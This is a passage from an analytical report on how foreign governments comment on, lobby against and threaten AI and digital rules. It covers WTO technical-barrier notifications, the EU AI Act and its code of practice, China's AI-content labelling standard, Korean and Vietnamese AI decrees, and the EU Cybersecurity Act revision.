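Da Fonseca Azevedo studied the committee's minutes and concluded in 2025 that members had asked important questions about AI rules, but that the discussion tended to stay superficial. Members rarely examined the merits of a question in depth or proposed technical solutions. Governments also settled many concerns privately, so outsiders learned little about the outcomes.

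The exchange about source code supports this judgement. The behaviour of most modern AI systems depends largely on weights, which are numbers the system learns from data and which the source code doesn't contain. An inspector who reads the code of a hiring program that is biased against women may find no sign of the bias, because it is in the weights. Access to the trained model would often be more useful. China could have suggested this, or the EU could have raised it when defending its rule, but in the published accounts they argued only about whether to keep the rule.

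The European Parliament did propose it, 15 months after China's first objection. The final Act adopts a version of this idea for the outside bodies that certify some high-risk systems. They may get access to the trained model as a last resort, whereas the draft would have given them the source code. The TBT committee discussed the rule several times without finding this technical improvement.

Defenders of the process argue that early questions prevent formal disputes by letting governments clear up misunderstandings before a rule becomes law. Da Fonseca Azevedo largely agrees, and lists avoiding trade problems and improving drafts among the benefits of notification. Locks adds that the TBT Agreement can help prevent needless differences between countries' AI rules.

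China has not brought a formal dispute over the Act, which is consistent with this argument. The threat of one would have been fairly credible, because China and the EU both belong to the interim arrangement that replaces the missing Appellate Body, so a ruling could have become binding. However, few concerns about drafts lead to a dispute, so the lack of one here is unsurprising. The EU has also postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems, so Chinese companies have less to complain about for now.

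The two governments may have had a better discussion elsewhere. The Commission presented the Act to China at a high-level digital dialogue in Beijing, according to EU Reporter. Private talks can go into more detail, but other governments can't learn from them, and outsiders can't check whether they made the rule safer.

Preventing a dispute also does not necessarily improve a rule. *The European Union's AI Act*, a critical legal study of the Act's design, finds good reasons to doubt that it will protect people effectively. No government made that argument in the reported exchanges with China and Canada.

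### The rules for the most capable models came later

The 2021 draft sorted AI systems by their intended use, which works for a program that ranks job applicants but not for a model that can write software, give medical advice and plan a holiday. The EU added rules for such general-purpose models in stages. The Slovenian text of November 2021 mentioned general-purpose systems mainly to exclude them from the law. In December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, the Council wanted to apply some high-risk duties to them, with the details to follow. Parliament proposed separate duties for the underlying models in June 2023, and the negotiators agreed on the final version that December.

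Under the final Act, all developers of general-purpose models must document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess risks, run tests, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The law presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10^25 calculations. These are the law's most important provisions for advanced AI.

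The notification of November 2021 can't have covered the rules for general-purpose models, since nobody had written them yet. The TBT committee recommends that a government file a revised notification when it substantially redrafts a rule, so that others can comment again. Locks in June 2023 and da Fonseca Azevedo in 2024 both describe only EU/850, and neither mentions a new notification for general-purpose models. This doesn't prove that there was none, but the EU probably never opened these rules to comment at the WTO. If so, foreign governments couldn't comment through the WTO on the duties for the most powerful models, although they could comment on AI in lifts.

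Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act on 14 June 2023, and the negotiators reached their deal almost six months later, so the EU easily had time for a 60-day comment period in between. But it would have had to notify the WTO of a text that only one of its two legislators supported. The deal produced a single text, but by then there was hardly any chance of changing it.

It is hard to say whether this made the rules worse. Judging by the requests from China and Canada, foreign governments might mostly have asked for lighter duties. That pressure also came from inside the EU anyway. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of these models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules, partly to protect European start-ups. But the British government had by then set up a team to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. It could have told the EU which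 tests worked, and that might have strengthened the rules.

Foreign companies did get a say later. The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts wrote between September 2024 and July 2025 with input from about a thousand participants, including the large American developers. The code is voluntary, so it isn't a technical regulation, and the EU had no duty to notify it as one.

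## China's labelling standard and the AI rules that are never notified

China, the only government that questioned the EU's AI Act in the TBT committee, opened an AI rule of its own to foreign comments in October 2024. The draft, G/TBT/N/CHN/1921, was a national standard for labelling AI-generated text, pictures, sound and video. Other governments could comment from 17 October to 16 December, the 60 days that the committee recommends as a minimum. With 47 days left, the Philippine enquiry point told local stakeholders about the draft in the Bureau of Philippine Standards' *Notice to Relevant Stakeholders* (2024), which also explained how to request the full text in English.

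The standard requires an explicit label, which people can see or hear, and an implicit label, which is stored in the file's metadata. On a picture, the text marking it as AI-generated must be at least 5 percent as tall as the picture's shorter side is long. A picture 1,000 pixels wide and 1,500 pixels tall therefore needs text at least 50 pixels tall. The metadata must also identify the service that made the picture.

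Norton Rose Fulbright's *China's proposed AI labelling regulations* explains that the standard implements a broader set of measures, which China's internet regulator drafted to deal with deepfakes. The measures set out what online platforms should do when a label is missing. For example, if a platform finds an implicit label in an uploaded video, it must mark the video as AI-generated. According to Inside Privacy's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI generated content*, if the platform finds no implicit label but a user reports the video, it should mark the video as possibly AI-generated. If the only evidence is something else, such as a visible mark from an AI tool, it should mark the video as suspected of being AI-generated.

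China adopted the standard on 14 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee adopted standard on labeling method*, and it took effect on 1 September. That interval is about two weeks short of the six months governments should normally allow. NIST, the US standards agency, says a shorter interval is acceptable if waiting six months would defeat the rule's purpose.

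Public accounts of the standard apparently don't name any government that commented or trace any change in the text to a foreign comment, though governments may have commented privately. China adopted the standard 88 days after the deadline, which was long enough for corrections but probably not for a new approach. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether comments improve AI rules, and is more useful for understanding which AI rules reach the WTO.

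China notified its labelling standard partly because the standard is compulsory. China has both mandatory and recommended national standards, as Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* explains. In the TBT Agreement, a "standard" is always voluntary, so a mandatory Chinese standard can count as a technical regulation despite its name. Governments sometimes dispute whether a standard is really voluntary. The United States, for instance, argued that a Chinese draft standard on vehicle cybersecurity would in practice become a requirement.

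### How many digital rules reach the WTO

Da Fonseca Azevedo estimates that by June 2025 governments had notified more than 500 measures on digital products and raised about 50 specific trade concerns about such products. The estimate comes from a search for many keywords, including "software", "robot", "cyber" and "AI". The search returned 3,859 results, and sorting them by hand eliminated about seven in eight. The remaining measures cover drones, 5G equipment, self-driving vehicles and software in medical devices as well as AI, so far fewer than 500 are AI rules.

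Sorting by hand also makes the figures imprecise, as da Fonseca Azevedo acknowledges. A mid-2024 version of the count had around 500 measures and 51 concerns. A running total can't fall, so the later figure of 50 concerns must reflect rounding or different decisions about what counts as digital. Lachmann (2025), in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements*, used stricter criteria and found 47 concerns by the summer of 2025. Lachmann left out, for example, concerns only about the location of testing laboratories or a government's failure to notify.

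By any of these counts, digital rules attract far more objections than other rules, with roughly one concern for every ten or eleven notifications, compared with one for every 70 overall. Some concerns are about rules that nobody notified, so these ratios don't give the share of notified rules that drew an objection. China, the EU or the United States took part in all but one of Lachmann's 47 concerns, and smaller developing countries hardly appear.

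Discussion has not improved as governments have raised more objections. Since 2015, they have shifted from asking for information to challenging the substance of digital rules, and they often repeat earlier statements. By November 2025 they had raised China's encryption law 27 times, and Lachmann saw no sign that China was willing to adapt it. Repeating an objection may still help the government that makes it, because it keeps up the pressure and satisfies companies at home.

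### When an AI rule is a technical regulation

The Appellate Body developed a three-part test in disputes over asbestos and sardines. A rule is a technical regulation if it applies to an identifiable product, lays down characteristics of that product, and is mandatory. The following table applies the test to three imaginary rules and to China's standard:

| Rule | Identifiable product? | Product characteristics? | Mandatory? | Technical regulation? |
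|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robot with built-in AI must stop when a person comes within a metre | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model sold as an online service must refuse to help people make weapons | Doubtful, since customers buy a service | Perhaps | Yes | Probably not |
| A developer must test a model for dangerous abilities before its own staff use it | No, since nobody sells anything | No, since the rule governs the developer's conduct | Yes | No |
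| AI-generated content must carry a label | Doubtful, since the duties fall on online services | Yes, a label | Yes | Unclear |

The robot is the easy case, because software inside a physical product raises few extra difficulties. Norland would have to notify the rule under the same conditions as its heater rule. When the United States questioned a Russian law requiring certain devices to come with Russian software pre-installed, Russia answered that the law was not a technical regulation. The United States replied that pre-installed software is a product characteristic, which seems right because the buyer receives the device and the software together.

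The online model is a harder case because the TBT Agreement excludes services. A customer in Norland types a question, and a data centre in Estmark sends back an answer, but no goods cross the border. If the company instead sells the model as a file that customers download and run themselves, it is less clear whether the agreement applies, because WTO members have never settled whether downloaded software is a good. South Korea once defended a standard for mobile internet software by arguing that the standard belonged under the services treaty.

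A model can also change after a customer has started using it. Speakers at a WTO session on intangible digital products such as AI discussed how changes in these products make them hard to regulate, according to eTrade for all's *Members discuss cybersecurity, intangible digital products, raise over 60 trade concerns*. If Norland describes in March the characteristics a model must have, an update in April may remove them.

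The duty to test before internal use clearly falls outside the TBT Agreement, so the agreement gives other governments no right to see Norland's draft of it, even if the draft is bad. Yet this duty could be one of the more important safety rules, since thieves can steal a dangerous model, or the model can cause harm inside the company, before anybody sells it.

### The argument over the AI Act

The AI Act mixes rules on what a system must be like with rules on what companies must do, so its status is disputed. Soprana, in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024), argues that the Act passes all three parts of the test because it applies to products that use AI, sets characteristics for them according to their risk, and is mandatory. Soprana also finds that the Act's bans on certain AI systems could conflict with the EU's obligations under the TBT Agreement and the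 services treaty.

The main doubt is about the second part of the test. The TBT Agreement covers a production method only if the method is sufficiently connected to the product's characteristics. A rule on how a heater factory treats its waste water, for instance, does not affect the heater's characteristics. In a dispute over EU restrictions on seal products, the Appellate Body overturned a finding that the restrictions were a technical regulation. The restrictions depended largely on who had hunted the seal and why, and a coat from an Inuit hunt can be identical to any other sealskin coat.

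The AI Act raises a similar problem because the same software might be high-risk when an employer uses it to rank job applicants and unregulated when a film club uses it to rank screenplays. But some requirements for high-risk systems, such as keeping logs, describe the product itself. A panel would have to decide which features matter most in the Act as a whole.

A more recent case over palm oil favours Soprana's view. The panel accepted that being "renewable" was a characteristic of a biofuel, even though a renewable fuel can be chemically identical to one that does not count as renewable. A later panel might likewise accept that an AI system's level of risk is a characteristic, but it would not be bound to follow the earlier one.

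Lachmann found that governments have mostly stopped arguing about the agreement's scope when others question their digital rules. Earlier, India had claimed that its telecoms rules fell outside the agreement because they served national security. The United States pointed out that the agreement lists national security among the legitimate aims of technical regulations. A government therefore can't take an AI product rule outside the agreement by calling it a security measure, although the label may make the government less willing to discuss the rule.

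Governments take little legal risk by notifying a rule that the TBT agreement might not cover. China said it had notified one regulation "to show good will", even though it considered some of the issues outside the agreement. According to the WTO, the TBT committee adopted guidelines in November 2026 to make it easier to share information voluntarily through notifications. Governments can already ask for comments on an AI rule even when they doubt that the agreement covers it.

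### What the services rules require

If an AI model is a service, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) applies instead. It places no general duty on governments to show each other drafts or take comments. Governments must publish relevant rules by the time they take effect, except in emergencies. They must also tell the WTO's services council, at least once a year, about new rules that significantly affect trade in the sectors they have agreed to open. Once a rule has taken effect, a comment can only lead to an amendment.

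About 70 WTO members, including the United States, the EU and China, agreed on additional rules for services in 2021. As far as practicable, they must publish drafts on licensing, qualifications and technical standards, give other members and interested persons a chance to comment, and consider the comments. This resembles the duty for goods, but it applies only in the sectors a member has opened, and "as far as practicable" leaves governments a lot of freedom. The rules might cover a requirement that developers obtain a licence before offering a model, but they are less likely to cover a duty to report accidents.

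Governments also rarely use the services council to question each other's digital rules. Lachmann counted six concerns about such rules there, compared with 47 in the TBT committee. One of the six, about cybersecurity rules in China and Vietnam, has been on the agenda since 2017.

### California and New York

The TBT Agreement also covers product rules made by states and provinces. Under Article 3.2, a national government must ensure that their technical regulations are notified, unless the content is substantially the same as that of a national rule it has already notified. The United States has notified Californian rules, including one on harmful chemicals in consumer products.

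California's law on advanced AI and New York's RAISE Act probably fall outside this duty, because they regulate what developers do and don't set the characteristics of the model that customers receive. The United States does not appear to have notified either law. If California instead banned the sale of any model that failed a particular test of whether it helps people make biological weapons, the rule would at least describe the model, but it would still be unclear whether the model was a good or a service.

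### Korea and Vietnam hear from industry anyway

South Korea's AI Basic Act reserves its main safety duties for systems trained with at least 10^26 calculations. CCIA (2025), an American technology trade association, commented on the draft decree that set this threshold. It accepted that the duties were not onerous but wanted the threshold removed. It argued that computing power is a poor measure of risk, because an efficient model such as China's DeepSeek-V3 would escape the duties despite having similar abilities to models above the threshold. It also said the threshold might discriminate against American companies and so conflict with Korea's commitments at the WTO and in its trade agreement with the United States.

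The argument about efficient models has merit, and a threshold based on abilities could make the rule stricter. But a regulator can estimate computing power before training starts, while someone has to test a model to learn its abilities. CCIA also proposed that, if Korea kept the computing threshold, it should exempt all fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. This could weaken the rule, since further training can remove a model's safeguards.

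The consultation on the decree ran until 22 December 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*, and the law took effect a month later. Korea kept the threshold but said it would generally defer investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. CCIA had asked for a delay of six months to a year. The delay weakens the rule, but CCIA's request may not have caused it, because Korean companies also had reason to want a delay. In August 2026, BSA (2026), a trade association for business software companies, asked Korea to postpone its detailed notice on the safety duties as well.

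CCIA's comments cite WTO rules but don't mention a WTO notification of the decree, and there is no clear sign that Korea made one. There is also no clear sign that Vietnam notified the WTO of a draft decree under its new AI law. Vietnam gave companies much less time to comment than Korea did, and BSA (2026) complained that they had only six days in February 2026, including a weekend. BSA wanted companies to have 72 hours instead of 24 to first report a serious incident involving a high-risk system. It also wanted only the companies using a system to report incidents, not those supplying it. This second change could have weakened the rule, because a supplier may be the first to notice that the same fault is affecting many customers.

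Vietnam issued the decree on 30 April and put it into effect the next day, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). If the decree is a technical regulation, the six days for comments and the one day before it took effect were both far shorter than the TBT committee recommends.

Both countries could hear from foreign companies without the WTO. Other governments could have written too, but without a notification neither country had to tell them about the drafts or discuss their comments. In May, five American business groups wrote to Vietnam's prime minister and copied the US embassy. Their letter, BSA's *Quan ngại của Cộng đồng Doanh nghiệp Hoa Kỳ* (2026), appealed to a joint statement on trade in which the United States and Vietnam had promised to deal with non-tariff barriers. The groups asked for 18 to 24 months before the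 law applied to new AI systems, and for a proper consultation on the list of high-risk systems, which Vietnam had not yet published in early June.

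## Objections backed by trade threats: the EU's AI and cybersecurity rules

The American business groups that wrote to Vietnam's prime minister appealed to a trade deal rather than to the WTO's comment process. Governments also bypass that process. While China was questioning the EU's draft AI Act in the TBT committee, the United States sent its requests privately to officials who could edit the text. In 2025 the United States sent an unpublished letter objecting to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. In 2026 China warned the EU of countermeasures over a planned cybersecurity law.

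### The American requests of 2022

The United States put its requests in a non-paper, a document diplomats use to state a position without formally committing their government. According to EURACTIV's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules*, the United States sent the paper in October 2022 to the Commission and to selected officials in some EU capitals. Much of it repeated feedback the United States had given EU lawmakers that March. The public learned of the paper because EURACTIV obtained a copy.

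The Czech Republic was chairing the Council's work on the Act at the time. In the U.S. government's *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022), American officials went through the Czech draft in detail. The following table compares their main requests with the final Act:

| American request | Final Act of 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude simple rule-based software from the definition of AI | Preamble excludes systems that only follow rules set by people | Granted |
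| Judge the risk of each system individually, and let companies appeal | Developers can exempt a system on the high-risk list if it poses no significant risk, but get no special appeal | Partly granted |
| Move duties from developers of general-purpose AI to the companies that build on it | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce risks themselves | Refused for the most capable models |
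| Let the owner of source code join in decisions about access to it | Owner has no such role | Refused |
| Return or destroy confidential material after use | Authorities must delete data they no longer need | Mostly granted |
| Delete or define "digital sovereignty" as an aim of technical standards | Article on standards no longer contains the phrase | Granted |
| Give like-minded countries a place in a subgroup of the EU's AI Board | No such place | Refused |

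The first two changes lowered protection somewhat, since fewer systems have to meet the high-risk requirements. But they are weak evidence of American influence. Slovenia had begun to narrow the definition almost a year earlier, and the Czech draft already exempted some systems that played only a minor part in a decision. American companies were also lobbying for themselves. *AI Act updated position* (2022), published by their European association, AmCham EU, a month after the non-paper, urged member states to support the Czech definition. CEPA, an American think tank, noted that some of the US concerns already had European support.

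The change most likely to have resulted from American influence is probably the deletion of the phrase "digital sovereignty", which mainly worried foreign suppliers. Deleting it made no difference to safety.

The non-paper also helps to date the two conditions limiting inspectors' access to source code, since American officials were already discussing them two months before the Council adopted them. The United States had sent its first feedback in the same month that China first objected in the committee, so either government could have prompted the limits, as could the companies that disliked the rule. A company with a role in the decision might point inspectors to a quicker test, but it could also use that role to delay an investigation of its own product.

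The United States was partly right about general-purpose AI. It said developers often can't know how customers will use a model, so requiring all of them to manage the risks of every use would be burdensome and sometimes impossible. Suppose a bank builds a loan-scoring program on a model bought from a developer. The developer has never seen the bank's loan data and can't check whether the program is fair. But the bank can't easily find out whether the same model would help someone design a biological weapon, and couldn't retrain it if it did. Moving most duties to the bank would have made it responsible for a weapons risk it couldn't manage.

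The final Act splits the work more sensibly by making only the developers of the most capable models manage risks that come from the model itself. The American comment may have helped the EU see the problem, but Parliament wrote much of the solution later. In March 2023, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) was still objecting to the treatment of general-purpose AI and to regulators' access to source code.

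The non-paper's one mild warning was that many American agencies would probably stop sharing information with European partners if the Act exposed the agencies' methods to EU regulators. This was a consequence of the rule itself, not a threat to punish the EU in some other area of trade. The EU partly addressed this concern in the final Act, which exempts foreign authorities that cooperate with the EU, whether informally or under agreements, but only for law enforcement and judicial cooperation.

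### The letter against the code of practice

By 2025 the requests were blunter. The third draft of the code of practice came out on 11 March, and the following month the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments. Its main demand was that the EU not adopt the code in its current form, according to *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025). *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli) cited a person familiar with the letter, who said it called the code excessively burdensome. The United States also offered to make its technology experts available to EU officials.

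Nobody outside the governments involved can check which measures the letter singled out. The companies were more specific in public. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the code "unworkable and infeasible" in February and said Meta would not sign it as it stood. A Google executive objected to its demands on copyright and third-party testing. Kaplan was also unusually open about taking Meta's complaints to the US government, saying the company would make sure the administration understood what it was experiencing.

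The third draft and the final code of 10 July differ less than one might expect:

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments on the most serious risks | 16 | 10 | Mostly merged |
| Risks that developers must always assess | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | The same four, plus a set procedure for finding others | Slightly strengthened |
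| Outside evaluation before release | Required, with exceptions for similarly safe models and when no suitable evaluator can be found | Required, with similar exceptions | About the same |
| First report of a serious incident | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | About the same |

The final code gives developers five days to report the theft of a model's weights. Reducing the number of commitments partly met the complaint about burden, but signatories still have to do most of the work that the March draft required. Google signed the code even though its objection to third-party testing failed, while Meta refused to sign.

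The most criticised weakening of the code came before the letter, so the letter can't have caused it. The first two drafts required developers to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, and the third moved it to a list of optional risks. Fortune (2025) reported that later in March, lawmakers who had helped write the AI Act warned that the EU might water down the rules under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration. Earlier pressure might have caused the change. Vice President Vance had attacked heavy AI regulation in a speech in Paris in February, and companies had been objecting all winter. Some experts also thought the code should concentrate on a few extreme dangers.

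The companies also had good access, and were negotiating the details of the text while the US government was asking the EU not to adopt it. Euronews (2025) quoted a report in which campaigners complained that civil society groups and small firms could do little in the workshops except upvote questions with emojis. In another Euronews article, an EU official described American companies as "very proactive" and saw no sign that the change of administration had made them pull back.

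The Commission intended to go ahead regardless, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*. The code came out about ten weeks after its 2 May deadline. The letter may have contributed to the delay, but copyright holders were also unhappy with the draft. The legal duties still began on 2 August, so the delay mainly left companies with three weeks to prepare instead of three months.

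### Postponing the AI Act

The EU made much larger concessions in the Digital Omnibus on AI, its package to simplify the AI Act. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and the Council adopted it on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359)*.

The package mostly delays the rules on high-risk systems. The rules for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, according to Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes*. Systems built into products such as lifts have until 2 August 2028, a year longer than before. Digital Policy Alert notes that the May deal also removes AI in machinery from the Act's direct scope and lets the Commission write separate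 safety requirements for it under the EU's machinery law. These changes dilute the Act, at least for a time, but the package also strengthens it with a new ban, described in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people.

As of December 2026, the delays apply to the high-risk rules but not to the main duties for the most capable models. The EU is handling data protection and cyber incident reporting in a separate package. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) set out member states' position on that package in October.

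Critics called the deal a surrender to Big Tech, according to a news report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The timing gives their view some support. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. In July, the Commission had ruled out any pause of the AI Act, but it proposed one in November. Five days later, the US commerce secretary linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, replied that the rules were not up for negotiation (Reuters, 2025).

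The evidence for a European cause is stronger. The same news report attributes the simplification drive to businesses' complaints that overlapping rules made it hard to compete with American and Asian rivals. The Council's background to the deal, reproduced by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, begins with two reports on Europe's economy and a request from EU leaders in October 2024, before Trump's re-election. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were also late, and American officials had been right to worry in 2022 that testing bodies might not be ready in time.

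The EU's choice of what to delay also suggests domestic motives. It left the rules on general-purpose models in place and gave relief to makers of machines and medical devices, many of which are European. If it had mainly wanted to please Washington, it would probably have started with the general-purpose rules, since the leading companies there are American and the US government had just complained. American companies that sell hiring software also benefit, and tariff threats may have weakened opposition to the package, but foreign pressure looks like a secondary cause at most.

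### China and the Cybersecurity Act

On 20 January 2026, the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would deal with "non-technical risks". These include the chance that a foreign government could make a supplier disrupt its service or hide weaknesses in its products, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026). The Commission could name a country as a cybersecurity concern. Suppliers with ties to that country could then count as high-risk, and the EU could shut them out of essential infrastructure. Mobile operators would have up to 36 months to remove such suppliers' components from the most important parts of their networks. Most observers took China to be the main target, though the draft did not name it.

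China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, sent comments to the Commission on 17 April and published a summary three days later. It asked the EU to:

- remove the provisions on countries posing cybersecurity concerns;
- remove those on non-technical risks;
- delete or substantially revise the criteria for high-risk suppliers and the restrictions on them.

The ministry argued that the draft could break several WTO agreements, including the TBT Agreement, and intrude on member states' control of their national security. It said that if the EU adopted the draft and discriminated against Chinese companies, China would "have to take corresponding countermeasures". Within days, a spokesperson named the Chinese laws that could serve as the legal basis for countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *China urges EU to heed concerns regarding cyber law revision, reserves right to act* (2026).

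Seven months later, China got much of its first request. EU governments dropped the plan to designate countries because they feared Chinese retaliation, according to a Politico story cited in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security risks* (Kitson, 2026). *Cybersecurity Act* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026) relies on the same story, so it isn't independent confirmation.

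The other requests were less successful. Governments still want to assess risks connected with foreign countries and to ban or remove dangerous equipment, but they would judge individual companies, so Huawei, the Chinese network equipment maker, remains exposed. Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers from 5G networks* reports that in September governments had also proposed a more flexible deadline than 36 months. None of this was law by early December, and the European Parliament still has a say. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member, has already criticised the retreat.

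Dropping country designations probably weakens the draft. Suppose ten companies from one country make control equipment for power grids, and that country's government can order any of them to help its spies. Under the Commission's plan, the EU could restrict all ten after one decision about the country. Under the governments' plan, the EU would have to assess each company separately, and an eleventh could sell equipment until the EU assessed it too. The benefit is that a grid operator could keep buying from a company that turns out to be safe.

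Fear of retaliation was only one possible cause. According to the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2026), several governments had asked by May whether the EU had the legal power to adopt the draft, and many wanted clearer rules for identifying high-risk suppliers. These doubts overlapped with China's argument about national security, but governments had good reason to protect their own power over national security without Chinese encouragement.

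Most of their recorded objections, however, were about who should decide. In June, Estonia wanted member states to help identify the countries of concern, which assumes that the EU would still identify some. Sweden supported European rules because a more voluntary approach to 5G networks had produced different rules in different countries. Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial* reports both positions. The Dutch government came closer to opposing the power itself. It was concerned about designating entire countries and cited economic, legal and geopolitical consequences, according to Xinhua's *EU cybersecurity revision could cost the Netherlands up to 2.2 bln euros* (2026).

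Cost also mattered, though the estimates came from interested parties. A study for a Dutch-Chinese business council estimated that Dutch companies would lose between 290 million and 2.2 billion euros in the first year. A report by the accounting firm KPMG and China's chamber of commerce in Brussels estimated that the EU would lose 367.8 billion euros over five years if it had to replace Chinese suppliers.

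If Politico's account is right, the threat had some effect, because doubts about procedure are a better reason to redraft a power than to abandon it. The evidence is still weaker than in Saudi Arabia's case, where the government itself said it had delayed a label because of foreign concerns. And China's power to retaliate would have worried European governments even if its ministry had never sent a comment.

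### How the pressure differs from a notified comment

| | Comment on a notified draft | US non-paper, 2022 | US letter, 2025 | China's comments, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Often private, but committee minutes are public | Leaked | Text unpublished | China published a summary |
| Reasons | Usually about trade and evidence | Detailed, often with new wording | Mostly unknown | Trade law, EU powers and economic harm |
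| Duty to reply | Government must consider the comment and discuss it on request | None | None | None for the comments themselves |
| Link to other interests | None in the procedure | Warning about information-sharing | None reported, but the two sides were in a wider trade conflict | Warning of countermeasures |

The formal WTO process is not clearly more public than objections made outside it. China published its demands and its warning, while many governments keep their WTO comments off ePing. The 2025 letter was the worst of the four for outsiders, who can't tell whether it made a sound technical point that the EU should have accepted.

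The quality of the reasons doesn't depend much on the channel either. The non-paper was more detailed than the reported exchanges between China and the EU about the AI Act, and its proposal to return or destroy confidential files could have improved the rule. China's summary includes no other safeguard against a supplier that its own government can control. Xinhua's *Chinese business community says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs* (2026) reports that a Chinese trade body asked the EU in July to judge products by their performance. That would catch a badly made router, but it might miss a good one whose maker later adds a weakness through a software update.

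A duty to reply would have made more difference. The EU did not have to tell the United States why it kept outside evaluation in the code, or tell China whether performance tests would be enough. Other governments can also learn from public replies.

The link to other trade interests matters most because it can change the result without changing anyone's mind about the risk. In Lam's model, Norland gave up its heater rule once the possible loss rose from 60 million to 120 million euros, even though the rule would prevent the same number of house fires in both cases. Estmark could add the other 60 million by threatening a tariff on Norland's timber.

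### Replacing the pressure or adding to it

A formal comment process might replace some of this pressure. The United States asked in 2022 for a way to give input to the EU's AI Board and offered its experts in 2025, so it had some interest in a technical discussion. Since the EU probably had no duty to notify the code of practice, a letter was an obvious way for a foreign government to object. If the EU had invited written comments on the March draft and published them with its replies, American officials would have had to name the measures they disliked and explain why, and other governments could have disagreed with them. Publishing a threat alongside the comments might also embarrass the government that made it.

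The United States objected to the AI Act in a private non-paper, although it could have commented formally through the WTO. This choice was rational because the non-paper went to governments that were revising the text, while WTO comments went to the Commission, which could not rewrite the draft alone. A formal comment process could compete with private lobbying only if comments reached the people who can change the text.

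China's campaign is better evidence that formal channels add to the pressure, because China used every available forum while maintaining its trade threat. It commented on the draft during the Commission's public feedback period, which ran until 12 May according to BIIA, a business information association. It then raised the draft at a WTO meeting on 20 and 21 May. *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act* (Feng, 2026) reports an EU answer at that meeting only on the other bill, which concerns industrial policy. *WTO: China slams EU's revised Cybersecurity Act* (Kanth, 2026) describes how China repeated its demands in the WTO's services council in early June.

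Notifying the WTO of a draft can also alert powerful governments that would otherwise have missed it. Indonesia's food labels are the clearest example, because notification helped multinational companies get the EU involved. This risk is smaller for a large jurisdiction, because foreign governments and companies already follow its drafts closely. The US government, for example, did not need a WTO notice to learn about the EU's code of practice.

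A formal comment process would probably replace some private requests for technical changes, especially from governments without good contacts in the regulator's capital. It is unlikely to replace threats from China or the United States. Those threats work because of the size of the two countries' markets, and they would work just as well if the government making them also submitted a comment.

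## Italy's AI law and the EU procedure that can halt a draft

A WTO member has to consider foreign comments, but it can then adopt its draft unchanged. EU member states have given each other more power. Under *Directive (EU) 2015/1535* (2015), a state that drafts a technical rule must send it to the European Commission, which passes it on to the other member states. The state may not adopt the rule for the next three months, a period known as the standstill. Ireland's alcohol labelling rules went through this procedure in 2022, and Italy's AI bill in 2024.

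### How the standstill works

The procedure dates from 1984 and at first covered only products. In 1998 the EU extended it to services that companies provide online at a customer's request, so it covers many rules that the TBT Agreement may not. For example, if a member state required online chatbots to refuse to help people make weapons, it would normally have to notify the rule, whether chatbots count as goods or services.

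During the standstill, the Commission and the other states can react in two ways:

- A **comment** usually asks for clarification. The state must take it into account "as far as possible" but, as the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2022) confirms, has no legal duty to explain what it will do about it.
- A **detailed opinion** warns that the draft may obstruct trade within the EU or conflict with EU law. It extends the standstill to six months for products and four for online services. The state must tell the Commission how it intends to respond.

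A detailed opinion delays a draft but can't block it. Ireland, for instance, waited out the objections to its labels and then went ahead. The Commission can also freeze a draft for 12 months if it has proposed an EU law on the subject or, for products, if it announces that it will. The freeze extends to 18 months if the member states' governments adopt their position on the EU law in the meantime. If a state adopts a rule the Commission considers illegal, the Commission can take the state to the EU's Court of Justice.

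The court has added a penalty that the directive doesn't contain. The European Commission's *The notification procedure in brief* summarises two rulings. Under CIA Security (1996), national courts can refuse to apply a rule against private parties if the state should have notified it and didn't. Under Unilever (2000), they can do the same if the state notified the rule but adopted it during the standstill.

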